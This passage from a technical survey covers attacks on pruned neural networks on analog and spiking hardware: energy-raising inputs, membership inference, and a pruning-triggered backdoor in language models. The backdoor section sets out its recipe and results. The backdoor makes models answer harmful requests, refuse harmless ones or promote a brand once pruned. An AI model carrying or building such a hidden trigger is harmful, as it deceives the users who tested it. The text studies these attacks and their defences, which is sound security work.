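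The increase is limited, because a device can't do more work than it would if it skipped nothing. For ResNet-18, ordinary photographs already leave 59% of the activations non-zero, so an attack could raise their number by at most about 1.7 times. Spiking networks can be affected more, because they do almost no work when their neurons are silent. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) describe an attack that raised the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left the answer unchanged for at least 98% of inputs. A single fixed pattern added to every input, such as a light in a camera's field of view, raised the number by 9% to 24%. They calculated energy from published figures for Intel's Loihi, a digital chip, and did not measure it.

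This kind of attack should have less effect on an ordinary crossbar than on Cnvlutin. The ADCs convert every column whatever the inputs are, so extra non-zero inputs raise only the energy of the cells and the circuits that drive the rows. Pruned cells that remain in the crossbar add to this increase because they still conduct some current. Structured pruning removes those cells and also lowers the maximum energy an attacker can make the crossbar use, because missing rows and columns use none.

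Analog designs that skip whole crossbars are more exposed. Suppose a crossbar has 64 rows and each input is zero 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 64 inputs are zero 53% of the time, so the crossbar runs the other 47%. If an attacker raises the share of non-zero inputs from 1% to 2%, it runs 73% of the time. Dang and colleagues' accelerator groups inputs that tend to be zero together, so the real figures would differ, but an attacker could try to break up those groups.

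Defences against these inputs have worked poorly. Krithivasan and colleagues tried setting small activations to zero, adversarial training, and reducing the precision of the images. Setting small activations to zero undid only 6% to 8% of the attack's effect on sparsity, even with a 5% loss of accuracy, and the other methods did little better. The inputs are easier to detect than to defend against. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) suggests monitoring activation sparsity, which a crossbar design could do by counting non-zero inputs before the digital-to-analog converters. A device with a small battery could also limit the number of requests, which would help against ordinary inputs sent too often.

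### Language models that turn harmful when pruned

A supplier can use pruning to trigger an attack. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built language models that behave normally until the user prunes them. The attacker has access to the model only before publishing it. The user downloads the model, checks it and prunes it with standard software, which removes the weights that were suppressing the harmful behaviour.

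The attacker starts by predicting which weights the user will prune. Different pruning methods tend to remove the same weights, so one score is enough. The score is a weight's absolute value multiplied by the typical strength of its input. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour into the 50% of weights with the highest scores, leaving the others unchanged. Finally, the attacker trains only the 1% or 5% of weights with the lowest scores to cancel that behaviour. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of these weights.

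The attack was tested on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda scores weights the same way the attacker does, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B behaved as the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% pruned | SparseGPT, 50% pruned | Wanda, 50% pruned |
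|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 9.3% | 95.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Refuse harmless requests | 1.1% | 93.9% | 67.8% | 98.4% |
| Mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 92.2% | 62.1% | 99.5% |

The attack was less reliable in other settings. With SparseGPT at 20% sparsity, for example, an attacked Llama model mentioned the brand in only 9.1% of its answers. Pruning also weakened the safety training of unattacked models. The original Qwen model complied with 7.7% of harmful requests before pruning and 22% after Wanda removed half its weights.

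Egashira and colleagues found no complete defence. SparseGPT and Wanda use sample text to score the weights. Using examples of refused requests as the sample cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 86.7% to 3.7% with SparseGPT, but only from 93.0% to 90.3% with Wanda. Restoring the repair weights worked well if the user knew which ones they were, but finding them in the attacked model was difficult. Reducing the pruned model's precision to 8 or 4 bits had little effect on the attack.

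Further training of the pruned model on general instructions improved its abilities but left the harmful behaviour in place. When half of the training examples showed refusals of harmful requests, the behaviour almost disappeared after five training steps. But a user who doesn't know what behaviour the attacker has hidden wouldn't know which examples to include.

### Analog deployments that could trigger the attack

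The attack works only if the owner obtains a finished network from someone else, prunes it by a predictable rule and doesn't retrain it in a way that removes the hidden behaviour. An engineer who downloads a language model, prunes individual weights once and programs the result into crossbars would meet these conditions. The analog hardware would not affect the attack unless its errors changed the model's behaviour.

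Many of the analog designs described earlier wouldn't meet the conditions for an attack that pruning triggers. Designers who train their own network only have to trust the suppliers of their data and software. If a supplier delivers a network that is already pruned, the harmful behaviour is active from the start, and the buyer's tests might find it. Methods that prune around a chip's defects are also hard to predict, because the attacker doesn't know which cells will be faulty.

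It is less certain whether the attack would survive pruning followed by long retraining. General training didn't remove the harmful behaviour in Egashira and colleagues' test, so retraining alone isn't guaranteed to remove it. Training with simulated analog noise could disturb the behaviour more, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test structured pruning, which removes whole rows, columns or channels. This would delete many of the weights carrying the harmful behaviour along with the repair weights, so the published attack might fail. An attacker who expected structured pruning could try to place the repair in the channels most likely to be removed.

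An analog device might also trigger such an attack even if nobody prunes the network. If the hardware stores weights as whole numbers from −7 to 7, it rounds any weight smaller than about 7% of the largest one to zero. The repair weights are among those most likely to be rounded to zero. Egashira and colleagues cite their own earlier attacks, in which reducing a model's precision had a similar effect. Noise and drift could also have this effect, though less predictably, and the attacker would have to make the repair sensitive to them.

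The language-model version is impractical on much of today's analog hardware because the models are too large. A model with 7 billion weights would fill about 1,700 chips like the one Lammie and colleagues used. The same idea could apply to a small image classifier, but Egashira and colleagues tested only language models.

The most useful precaution is to repeat the safety tests on the pruned network while it runs on the analog chip. Testing the downloaded file isn't enough, because the attacker designed that version to pass. The repeat tests would catch a model that answers most harmful requests, but they could miss a behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

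### Privacy of the training data

Pruning can also make a network reveal more about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. The attack exploits the fact that networks often respond differently to examples they were trained on. Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, argued that retraining after pruning increases this risk because the network trains on the same examples again and memorizes more of them.

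In one study, pruning changed a network's behaviour by different amounts for training examples and for new ones. An attack designed to use this difference to identify training examples outperformed eight existing attacks on pruned networks. The study's defence, which trains the network to make its predictions for the two groups more alike, reduced the risk while preserving sparsity and accuracy. The attack needs only the network's outputs, so it could in principle work on an analog accelerator, though noise there might blur the difference.

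But noise doesn't reliably protect private data. Sorrentino and colleagues repeated their simulated image-reconstruction attack on an unpruned spiking digit classifier with different hardware errors added. The table gives the network's accuracy and the average similarity of the reconstructions to real images.

| Added error | Network accuracy | Similarity of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0.328 |
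| Conductance drift | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Wrong bits in the weights | 73.0% | 0.406 |
| Random noise in the weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Shifted neuron thresholds | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Missing spikes | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Shifted thresholds and missing spikes reduced accuracy equally, but only the shifted thresholds improved the reconstruction. Random weight noise was the only error that gave clear protection, but it lowered accuracy by 17 points. An owner therefore can't use accuracy alone to judge how much a device reveals.

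Pruning changes weights systematically, so none of these errors is a good substitute for it. A test would have to run the reconstruction on a dense network and a pruned copy using the same simulated hardware, then repeat the comparison on a chip. It should also include membership inference, because a typical image of a class may reveal little about any one person whose data the designer used.
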